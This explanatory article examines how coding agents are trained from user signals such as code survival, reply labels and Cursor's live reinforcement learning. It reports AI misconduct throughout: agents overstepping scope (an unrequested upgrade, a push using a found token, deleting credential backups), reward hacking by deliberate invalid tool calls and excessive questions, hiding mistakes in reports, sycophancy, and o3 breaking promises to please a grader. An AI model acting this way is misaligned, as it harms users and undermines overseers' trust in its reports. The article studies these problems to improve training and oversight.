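Wang and colleagues measure the critic's predictions by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen successful segment higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the critic learned from | AUC for merge | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
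| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no rubrics | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.69 with the strict cut-off, 0.54 with the lenient one |

The benchmark tasks came from SWE-Gym, where an attempt succeeds if it passes automated tests. A critic trained only on those tasks did no better than guessing on real work. What this critic learned about passing tests was evidently a poor predictor of whether people keep the code.

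OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a summary for its users, compares the 0.69 for survival with the 0.58 for merges and concludes that survival is the stronger training signal. The full results support this less clearly. Without the rubrics, the two kinds of label perform almost equally, and adding the rubrics helped the survival critic but hurt the merge critic. The 0.69 also depends on the strict cut-off. The researchers tested each critic on its own kind of label, so the survival critic may have scored higher simply because survival is easier to predict, which would not make survival better evidence of what users want.

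With an AUC of 0.69, the critic still ranks 31 pairs in 100 wrongly, but it can help choose among several attempts at a task. The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. An attempt succeeds if the changed code passes tests the agent has not seen. On the 148 problems where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed, picking an attempt at random succeeded 57.9% of the time, and picking the one the survival critic scored highest succeeded 73.8% of the time. The merge critic, also trained with rubrics, reached 72.1%, a difference of only two or three problems.

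According to *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026), OpenHands uses the critic in its product to score the agent as it works. A low score can end the attempt or make the agent try again before anything reaches a human reviewer.

The researchers also used survival to choose examples for fine-tuning. They collected 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, and built two sets of the same size for comparison, one from the segments the critic scored highest and one at random. They then fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter coding model on each set:

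| Training examples | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 of 500 (46.6%) |
| Code survived in full | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 of 500 (47.8%) |
| Chosen at random | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |

Real survival labels selected better examples than chance did. The critic's gain of six problems out of 500 is much less convincing, because it amounts to 1.2 points, and a score near 50% on that many problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

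It is also uncertain whether a stronger model would benefit. The best models had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard later listed Claude Mythos at 93.9%. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested could recall some of the problems or solutions from training. Such recall matters less when comparing the fine-tuned versions here, since they all started from the same model.

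### Accepting the result and authorising the steps

These downstream tests all count solved problems, so an agent that solves one after searching through private files scores the same as an agent that stays within the request.

Some tests even reward doing more than the description specifies. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found that 18.8% had tests for functionality the description never mentioned. An agent that did only what the description specified could fail those problems. The improvement from 46.6% to 50.4% is therefore evidence of greater skill, but it does not show whether the agent became more or less likely to overstep.

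Under the linking rules of Wang and colleagues, the date-test session would have no survival label, because the user made the commits for the repair and the upgrade by hand, and the agent's own commit is on a branch that nobody has proposed to merge.

Suppose instead that the agent made both commits in one pull request. The repair changes 12 lines. The upgrade changes 2 lines of settings and 186 lines of a lockfile, a generated list of the exact library versions a project uses. If the pull request is merged before anyone notices the invoicing fault, survival is 200/200 = 1, and the upgrade counts as a complete success. If the user reverts the upgrade before the merge, survival is 12/200 = 0.06, and the repair gets the same low score because it is in the same segment.

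Leaving out the lockfile would raise the second figure to 12/14 = 0.86, which would change the segment from a failure to a success under the lenient cut-off. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues exclude lockfiles when they look for related fixes, because these files change in nearly every pull request.

The push adds no lines to either sum, so under each of these versions, survival is the same whether or not the agent used the token.

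Code survival also misses other kinds of overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the term "data overreach" for access to information that the task never authorised. Survival can't capture an agent reading such information, because reading a file changes no code. It can also miss deletions, because the formula counts only added and modified lines. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents*, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder, and the agent deletes the only backup of the production credentials along with the junk files.

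If the user had asked for the upgrade, the commit and the revert would look exactly the same, but the user would have rejected only the result, not the decision to upgrade. A developer who treats every revert as a rejection of the action would train the agent to avoid both requested and unrequested upgrades.

To judge whether an action was authorised, a developer has to compare it with what the user asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* defines an action as out of scope if it changed something or read a sensitive file and the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly. The definition does not depend on whether the task succeeded or whether anyone kept the result. Lim and Neo likewise have a model score how far an agent went beyond the user's mandate separately from how serious the consequences were. Under either approach, the agent's push with the token it found counts against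 it even though the push broke nothing.

The OpenHands rubrics offer a rough version of this judgement for every segment. A developer could choose segments whose code survived, then remove those marked for scope creep or risky actions before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not test this filter. It would discard a lot of data, since o3 marked 21.9% of the held-out segments for scope creep alone, and some of those marks will be wrong. Because it removes whole segments, it would also discard the correct date repair along with the push.

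## Reading approval from the user's next message

Users who object to an agent's work often say so in their next message. Unlike a revert, the message may show whether they disliked the result or never wanted the step at all. Developers label these messages in bulk with a language-model judge, a model that labels text according to written instructions. The fullest public account of this method for coding agents is *The Verification Horizon* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen Team.

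The team collected conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant they used in their daily work. It labelled the conversations and trained the agent on them directly, rather than using them to train a reward model. The team argued that a fixed reward model would only crudely approximate users' varied intentions, and that a stronger agent would learn to exploit the approximation.

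### How the judge labels a reply

The team first removes the assistant's reasoning and most of the tool output, and summarizes each tool call. The judge, Qwen 3.6 Plus, then labels each user message as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the response before it. The opening message is always neutral because no response precedes it.

The judge must separate the user's opinion from its own assessment, quote the words that support each label, and choose neutral when the evidence is ambiguous.

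To keep the two opinions apart, the judge fills in a separate field for whether the user's verdict was fair. In one of the team's examples, a user scolds the assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked. The label is negative, but the judge marks the verdict as unreasonable. In another, a user approves a function after glancing at its first line, missing that it never stops running. The label is positive, but the judge again marks the verdict as unreasonable, and the instructions forbid using such cases as good examples.

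In the second example, the user approves without endorsing. The fairness field could catch some of these cases, but only if the judge detects the problem. In the date-test case, the judge's input would include a summary of the push command but might not show where the access token came from.

More detailed rules cover common replies. "No, revert it" is negative, and so is repeating a request in different words, because it suggests that the assistant misunderstood the first time. A new requirement is normally neutral, even after "Okay", and becomes positive only if the user clearly accepts the earlier result or builds on it. If a message contains both praise and a complaint about an error, the label is negative.

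The rules are less consistent about choices the user left open. In one example, the assistant builds a login page using one authentication method, and the user asks for another. The judge should mark this as neutral because the user never named a method. But a different rule makes "I don't want X, I want Y" negative if the assistant has already built X. A developer studying initiative would want to keep this case, because the agent made a choice on its own and the user overruled it.

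### What the engineers' replies contained

The dataset has 125,528 conversations and 535,737 labelled rounds, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's full response. After the opening rounds, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge gave each negative message one of six reasons:

| Reason | Share of negative labels | What a user might object to |
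|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 56.6% | The code crashes |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | A requested feature is missing |
| Overaction | 6.3% | The assistant changed colours without being asked |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | An installation has run for half an hour |
| Communication | 2.1% | The explanation is unclear |

Overaction is the category closest to unwelcome initiative. Its 6.3% share amounts to about 5,200 labels, or 1.3 in every 100 replies. In one case an engineer told the assistant to stop editing code while they were still discussing the approach, and in another an engineer asked why it had overwritten an old file.

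This share probably understates how often users objected to unrequested work. When several reasons apply, the judge must choose the one ranked first in a fixed order, and overaction ranks below execution errors, misunderstandings and omissions. A complaint about a bug in an unrequested feature would therefore count as an execution error. Tang and colleagues allowed several labels for each episode of pushback and found overreach in 10.20% of episodes.

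The 20.0% negative rate is also well below SWE-chat's pushback rate of nearly half of all turns. This may be partly because SWE-chat counts changed requirements as pushback, while the Qwen judge often marks them as neutral.

The Qwen Team reports that the judge rated 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable. In conversations the judge classed as failures, an average of 60.8% of replies were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The team takes this as evidence that the labels are sound, but the judge produces both kinds of label in the same answer, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong. The team doesn't report how often the judge's labels matched those of human readers.

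*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge with human annotators on ordinary chatbot conversations. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human label for only 55% of messages, and only 30% of the messages it called negative really were. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so the Qwen judge is probably more accurate, but nobody has measured by how much.

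### Three ways to train on the labels

The Qwen Team compared three training objectives. In the formulas below, yₜ is a token in the assistant's response, cₜ is all the text before it, π is the probability the model gives to that token, and E is the average over tokens.

Plain fine-tuning minimises −E[log π(yₜ | cₜ)]. It ignores the labels and teaches the model to copy every response, including those that users rejected.

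Reweighted fine-tuning minimises −E[w log π(yₜ | cₜ)], where the weight w is 1.2 for responses with a positive label, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. The model still learns to copy rejected responses, but less strongly.

The third objective, span-level KTO, can make a rejected response less likely. It adapts KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), an existing method that learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need them in pairs. A span S is the agent's whole response to one user request, so it usually corresponds to a segment. Training compares the current model with π₀, a frozen copy from before training:

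r(S) = Σ [log π(yₜ | cₜ) − log π₀(yₜ | cₜ)]

The sum runs over the tokens in the span. If r(S) is above zero, the span has become more likely during training. The method then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent spans, to get a = r(S) − z. The loss is:

- −λ₊ σ(βa) for a positive span
- −λ₋ σ(−βa) for a negative span

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), β controls how sharply the loss responds to a, and λ₊ and λ₋ weight the positive and negative spans. Minimising the loss makes positive spans more likely and negative spans less likely.

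Suppose a user rejects a response of 1,000 tokens, with β = 0.01, λ₋ = 1 and z = 0. At the start r is 0, so the loss is −0.50. If training makes each token about 10% less likely, r falls to roughly −100 and the loss to −0.73. Taking r from −400 to −500 would lower the loss by only 0.01, so once a rejected response is very unlikely, making it even less likely barely changes the loss.

Neutral spans receive the plain fine-tuning loss, so the model learns to copy them. The judge may be careful not to call a new request approval, but training still makes the preceding response more likely. The table applies the rules to five replies the date-test user might have sent:

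| The user's next message | Likely label | Effect on the whole response, including the push |
|---|---|---|
| "No, revert it" | Negative | Less likely |
| The same request in other words | Negative | Less likely |
| "The date fix works, but the upgrade is wrong" | Negative | Less likely |
| "Now add a currency converter" | Neutral | Copied |
| "Great, the test passes" | Positive | More likely |

The third reply would discourage the repair that the user had just praised, while the last would encourage the unnoticed push.

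### What the training changed

Span-level KTO gave the best results on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, plain fine-tuning solved 54.2% of problems, reweighting about 55.2% and span-level KTO 59.8%. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, span-level KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%.

The pattern was different on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the standing instructions of its coding tool and is the closest of the five benchmarks to a test of respecting limits. Plain fine-tuning scored 62.3%, reweighting 67.0% and span-level KTO 67.4%, so pushing the model away from rejected responses added almost nothing to the gain from mild reweighting.

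The team also varied how much weight reweighted fine-tuning gives to rejected responses. The scores are averages over SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks:

| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding rejected responses lowered the score by 4.6 points. Removing whole conversations that had failed or been abandoned did not help much either. The team concludes that rejected responses still contain useful material, which is plausible, since a response with one bug may include dozens of sensible steps. But if that were the only effect, giving rejected responses half weight would have scored between discarding them and giving them full weight, and it scored lower than both. Some of the variation probably comes from noise or from training being sensitive to the weights.

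Given this result, the filter suggested for the OpenHands data, which would drop every segment marked for overstepping, might make the agent more restrained but also worse at programming.

Span-level KTO averaged 47.8% on the same three benchmarks with the best setting of β. Halving β gave 45.5% and doubling it gave 43.8%, both above plain fine-tuning. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one setting of β, but its size is probably overstated because the team used the same benchmarks to choose the setting and the best checkpoint.

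The team had another model score the agent's behaviour from 0 to 4 for each of the six kinds of complaint. On the SWE-bench Verified problems that the agents solved, span-level KTO improved all six scores, including overaction, by between 0.5% and 6.8%. On unsolved problems, the team highlights improvements in the scores for inefficiency (34.5%), communication (26.5%) and execution errors (13.9%).

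The overaction score covers unnecessary changes, destructive commands, needless dependencies and violations of the user's restrictions. It would probably penalise the library upgrade in the date-test case, but none of its six items covers credentials or private data. An agent working on a benchmark of bug reports also has few chances to push someone's branch or spend their money. The improvement is encouraging but weak evidence that the agent learned which unrequested steps users welcome.

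### Does moving on mean approval?

The Qwen Team describes a user who accepts a result and immediately adds a requirement as giving implicit approval, but it tells the judge to give a neutral label when a user simply moves on. The team's own figures support this stricter rule, since an average of about 39% of user replies contained no objection even in failed conversations. Some of those replies may have followed good early work, but a developer who treated them all as approval would reward many responses that did not lead to success.

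*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what neutral replies contain. It uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in return for free access to GPT models. In a sample of 10,000 replies, a judge classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive, much like the engineers' replies. The researchers then inspected 200 replies by hand. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the other 14% were relevant follow-up questions.

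An unrelated request is very weak evidence of what the user thought of the previous answer. The user may have been happy with it, or may have given up and tried something else.

To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues relabelled a neutral reply as positive if the user had praised an answer within two turns and the two messages were similar enough in meaning. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They had checked the idea on 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them. But those users had all praised something nearby, so the check doesn't cover users who move on without praising anything.

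When the user's reply is unclear, the researchers' instructions also let the judge label it positive or negative based on the quality of the answer itself. Such a label records the judge's opinion of the answer, which the Qwen Team's first principle is meant to exclude.

Another approach avoids labels altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its earlier response:

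Aₜ = log π(yₜ | o, cₜ) − log π(yₜ | cₜ)

Here o is the user's next message. If Aₜ is negative, the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies with a full sentence. When the user complains, the method can penalise the extra words without penalising the "yes". This would help with the date-test response, where span-level KTO cannot separate the repair from the upgrade.

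In the examples the researchers examined, Aₜ was close to zero when the user's next message was unrelated. It was occasionally slightly positive, so a change of subject could still count as weak approval.

None of these researchers asked users who had moved on whether they approved. Many responses also have no next message to interpret, because the last response in every conversation goes unanswered. These final responses make up nearly a quarter of all responses in the Qwen dataset. The date-test user committed the work and sent nothing more, so a method that relies on replies would have no evidence about the upgrade or the push.

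### What chat models learn from replies

Experiments with ordinary chatbots examine more closely how much the replies themselves contribute, with mixed results. However, chatbots rarely take actions that a user would need to authorise.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains, to 50.7% and 84.5%, and lowered the model's score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0% to 13.4%. The method evidently still works when some replies are irrelevant, but it works better when users comment on the answer.

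Liu and colleagues first trained two 7-billion-parameter models with standard KTO, using only whether feedback was positive or negative. They tested the models on WildBench, a set of long, detailed requests from real users. With feedback from WildChat, Mistral-7B's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while Vicuna-7B's fell from 26.0 to 24.3. With feedback from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, Vicuna's score fell more, to 21.3.

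The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer twice, once using the complaint and once from the original request alone, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on each set. The rewrites that used the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench. In the largest drop, Mistral scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

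Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow the actual request less closely. A reward model's scores for the two kinds of rewrite fit this explanation. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher than the other in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. These shares rose to 48% and 44% when it was also given the complaint.

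Training an agent to anticipate the user's next message could encourage it to overreach. Suppose a user asks for a repair, sees the result, and then asks for extra logging. If a developer trains the agent to give the response that would have satisfied both messages, it learns to add logging before anyone asks. That would please this user, but another might object. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues carries a similar risk because it treats a later message as guidance for the earlier response.

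Users may also praise behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot ignore its safety rules, and that users encouraged it when it complied. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

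The opposite error occurs when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request and the user complains. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases among the roughly 186,000 labels they used to train a reward model. In test cases where refusing was right, the reward model preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections, compared with 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, however, the corrections reduced how often it preferred a helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

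Training Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with the reward model raised its average score across six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%. None of the benchmarks tested safety, so the average would not have revealed a problem with refusals. About 0.3% of the labels had determined how the reward model treated refusals. Complaints about overaction make up only 1.3% of the engineers' replies, so a few hundred wrong labels among them might have a similarly large effect on whether an agent learns to overstep.

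## Training on live users, and the behaviour this rewards

The Qwen Team trained its agent on finished conversations. Cursor instead trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people using it that day, gives them the updated model, and trains again on their reactions. The data is plentiful and current, but a flaw in the reward can change the agent's behaviour in real projects within hours.

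### The five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues, who described the method in March 2026, call it real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. The editor logs how they respond.
3. Cursor's data pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
4. Training updates the model's weights to increase the reward.
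5. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, meaning things it does worse than the previous version.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The tests in step 5 include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task has a request of only 390 characters and a solution that changes 181 lines. The agent therefore has to make many decisions itself, but the published scores measure only how accurately it completes the tasks.

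The short training cycle limits which signals can be used. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In the date-test case, the user reverted the library upgrade after two days, by which time Cursor could have released nine newer versions. Training might already have counted the upgrade as a success because the user had committed it. Cursor has not published how long an edit must stay in place to count as kept. Waiting longer would catch more reverts, but the rewards would then be based on the behaviour of a model that users no longer had.

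### Why the data must come from the current model

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy, and data is on-policy if that same version of the model produced it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the rule that makes this matter:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action and R for the reward. J is the average reward, and ∇J is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. E is an average over the actions the current model would take. Logs from an older model give the wrong average, because that model chose its actions with different probabilities.

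Suppose an agent upgrades libraries unasked in 300 of every 1,000 sessions, and most users undo the upgrades. One round of training cuts the number to 100. If the developer trains on the old log again without correcting for the change, the log still contains 300 upgrades, so training discourages them as strongly as before. The agent may end up avoiding even the upgrades that users want. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason for keeping their data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, they find the reward noisy and need large batches to make progress.

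Old logs also contain no reactions to new behaviour. If the retrained agent starts asking before each upgrade, only new sessions can show whether users find the questions helpful.

### The earlier version for code completion

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. By September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

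The main problem was deciding when to suggest nothing. GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%, where the score was apparently the estimated chance of acceptance. Cursor trained Tab itself to suggest nothing when acceptance was unlikely. In Jain's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor used was more complicated and took the size of the suggestion into account.

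The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the reduction was mostly in suggestions they did not want. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, accepted suggestions would go from 300 to 303 and rejected ones from 700 to 487.

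This is good evidence that live feedback can teach a model to hold back. But a Tab suggestion does nothing until the user has seen and accepted it, while an agent may finish an unrequested step before the user knows about it.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reconstruction of the system, which uses an editor plugin called Continue. The plugin reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion is therefore recorded as having rejected it. VS Code's optional timer does the opposite, accepting an agent's edits after a delay, and both rules are poor measures of what the user thought.

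RLinf did not have enough users to test the loop, so it used a language model to score the completions from 0 to 10. Training on about 3,000 Python examples raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of an untrained 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same kind of score served as both the reward and the test, so some of this gain may come from learning to produce what the scoring model rates highly, and the test did not measure how people would have responded.

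### What Cursor's results leave out

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different groups of users receive different versions of a product. Jackson and colleagues report three changes, each of which could have several causes:

| Measure | Change | A possible cause other than better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | The agent attempts fewer difficult edits |
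| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | The agent is faster, so fewer users lose patience |
| Latency | −10.3% | The agent does fewer checks |

They do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative. If the percentages are relative, the improvements are modest. A relative fall of 3.13% would lower the 20.0% rate of negative replies in the Qwen data to 19.4%, or about six fewer negative replies in every 1,000.

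None of the three measures distinguishes requested from unrequested work. An extra feature counts as a persistent edit if it stays in the code, and the date-test agent's push would not count at all. Fewer dissatisfied messages could mean that the agent overstepped less often. But unrequested initiative accounted for only about a tenth of the pushback Tang and colleagues studied, so a 3% fall could come entirely from the other complaints. Out-of-scope actions could have become more or less common without affecting these results.

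### Two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training. In the first, Cursor discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward.

Discarding examples can still affect what the model learns, probably because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. On a hard task, most ordinary attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. Because examples with the broken call are discarded, training never makes that call less likely, so its share of the probability grows. Cursor solved the problem by keeping these examples and labelling them negative.

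Other filters could create the same loophole. A developer might reasonably discard every segment that the user interrupted, because the cause of the interruption was unclear. An agent could then avoid bad labels by provoking interruptions on tasks it was about to fail.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid over-eager editing, but nothing in this reward limited how often it asked. The share of responses with edits fell sharply, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it.

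### When to edit and when to ask

Cursor has not published the reward that caused the second problem, but a simple illustration shows how such an incentive arises. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −c if the user rejects it, while asking a question earns 0. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, the average reward for editing is:

p − c(1 − p)

Editing is better for the agent only if this is above 0, so p must exceed c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the agent edits only when it is more than 75% sure the user will keep the result.

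Now suppose that asking costs 1. Editing is better whenever p − c(1 − p) is above −1, so the threshold drops to (c − 1)/(c + 1), which is 50% when c = 3. The table gives the thresholds for other penalties:

| Penalty for a rejected edit (c) | Threshold if asking is free | Threshold if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

For example, a user asks for a program to accept dates like 03/04/2026 but does not say whether the day or the month comes first. The agent is 60% sure the day comes first. With a penalty of c = 3 for a wrong guess, guessing scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. The agent asks if there is no penalty for asking, but guesses if the penalty is 1, even though the model's ability, the request and the user are the same.

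In this illustration, the incentive reverses once the user has answered, because the agent may then be 95% sure of its edit, which would earn an average reward of 0.8. Cursor's real reward evidently lacked such a reversal. Holding the editing rate steady fixes the symptom, but the agent can still edit at the wrong moments.

The agent can also skip an unrequested step and earn 0. If it loses 1 point for asking, it will never ask whether to make an optional library upgrade. It will make the upgrade if p is above 75% and otherwise say nothing. An extra edit that users keep 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, so training encourages the agent to add it, even if users keep such edits only because they haven't read them.

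A developer could subtract a penalty, d, for each unrequested edit, which raises the threshold to (c + d)/(1 + c). With c = 3, a penalty of 0.5 raises it to 87.5%. A penalty of 1 removes any incentive to make unrequested edits, because even an edit that users are certain to keep earns a net reward of zero. The design of the reward therefore determines how much initiative the agent learns to take. But the developer has to know which edits were unrequested to apply the penalty, and can't tell that from acceptance data alone.

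### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives the model more to exploit, since every part of the system that collects and scores the data can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw in the system.

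In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Live users provide a check that a simulation may lack, because they can notice when they ask for a repair and get a fourth clarifying question instead.

But Cursor found the clarifying-question problem through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor found the broken tool calls. Cursor's staff also had to watch for strange behaviour in Composer 2's simulated training, where the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. They added rewards to correct these habits. An agent that used only the terminal would also give its user fewer changes to review in an editor such as VS Code, whose review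 list omits changes made through the terminal.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate tricks, also in simulated tasks. In one, the model was asked to rebuild a deleted feature and worked out the missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools. A real user might have been delighted with the result and never asked how the agent got it.

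Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but whether the reward captures what users want is disputed. Users can expose a trick only if it causes them trouble they can see and connect to the agent. They will notice constant questions within minutes and a faulty upgrade perhaps within days. The date-test user never noticed the push, so having more users like them would not have produced a bug report about it.

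An agent could also earn a higher reward by hiding its mistakes. Misreported work was a common complaint in the pushback that Tang and colleagues collected, which includes only the cases users caught. A report that leaves out the library upgrade would probably attract fewer complaints than one that mentions it. There is no published evidence that Composer learned to do this, but a reward for fewer dissatisfied messages would encourage this behaviour.

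Once a developer has found a bad step, it can correct it directly. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools after the model called one that did not exist. It then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it had given with it. The correction applies only to that turn, so it does not penalise the rest of a long session. A hint such as "the user did not give you this token" could discourage the push in the same way, but someone would first have to discover it.

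### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with a chatbot in April 2025, when users' ratings helped make an update to GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

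The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

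Real use exposed the problem within days, as Cursor's argument would predict, but by then the model had reached ChatGPT's users at large. The A/B test had wrongly favoured the model because users rated individual answers well without seeing the effect of constant agreement over time. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B results for Composer are the same kind of evidence, collected over an unstated period.

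The comparison is limited because thumbs are ratings the product asks for, whereas Cursor relies largely on what users do, and flattery doesn't make a broken program run. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and has not published a test of the thumbs reward alone. Its account supports the narrower conclusion that a reward from users can favour behaviour they would not endorse, and that their early reactions may not reveal it.

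OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves expert testers little time to assess each version, so a comparable safeguard would have to run automatically.

### Learning what the grader wants

An agent trained this way might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

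A model whose goal is to help behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developer, and the second if it seeks reward.

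The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
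|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

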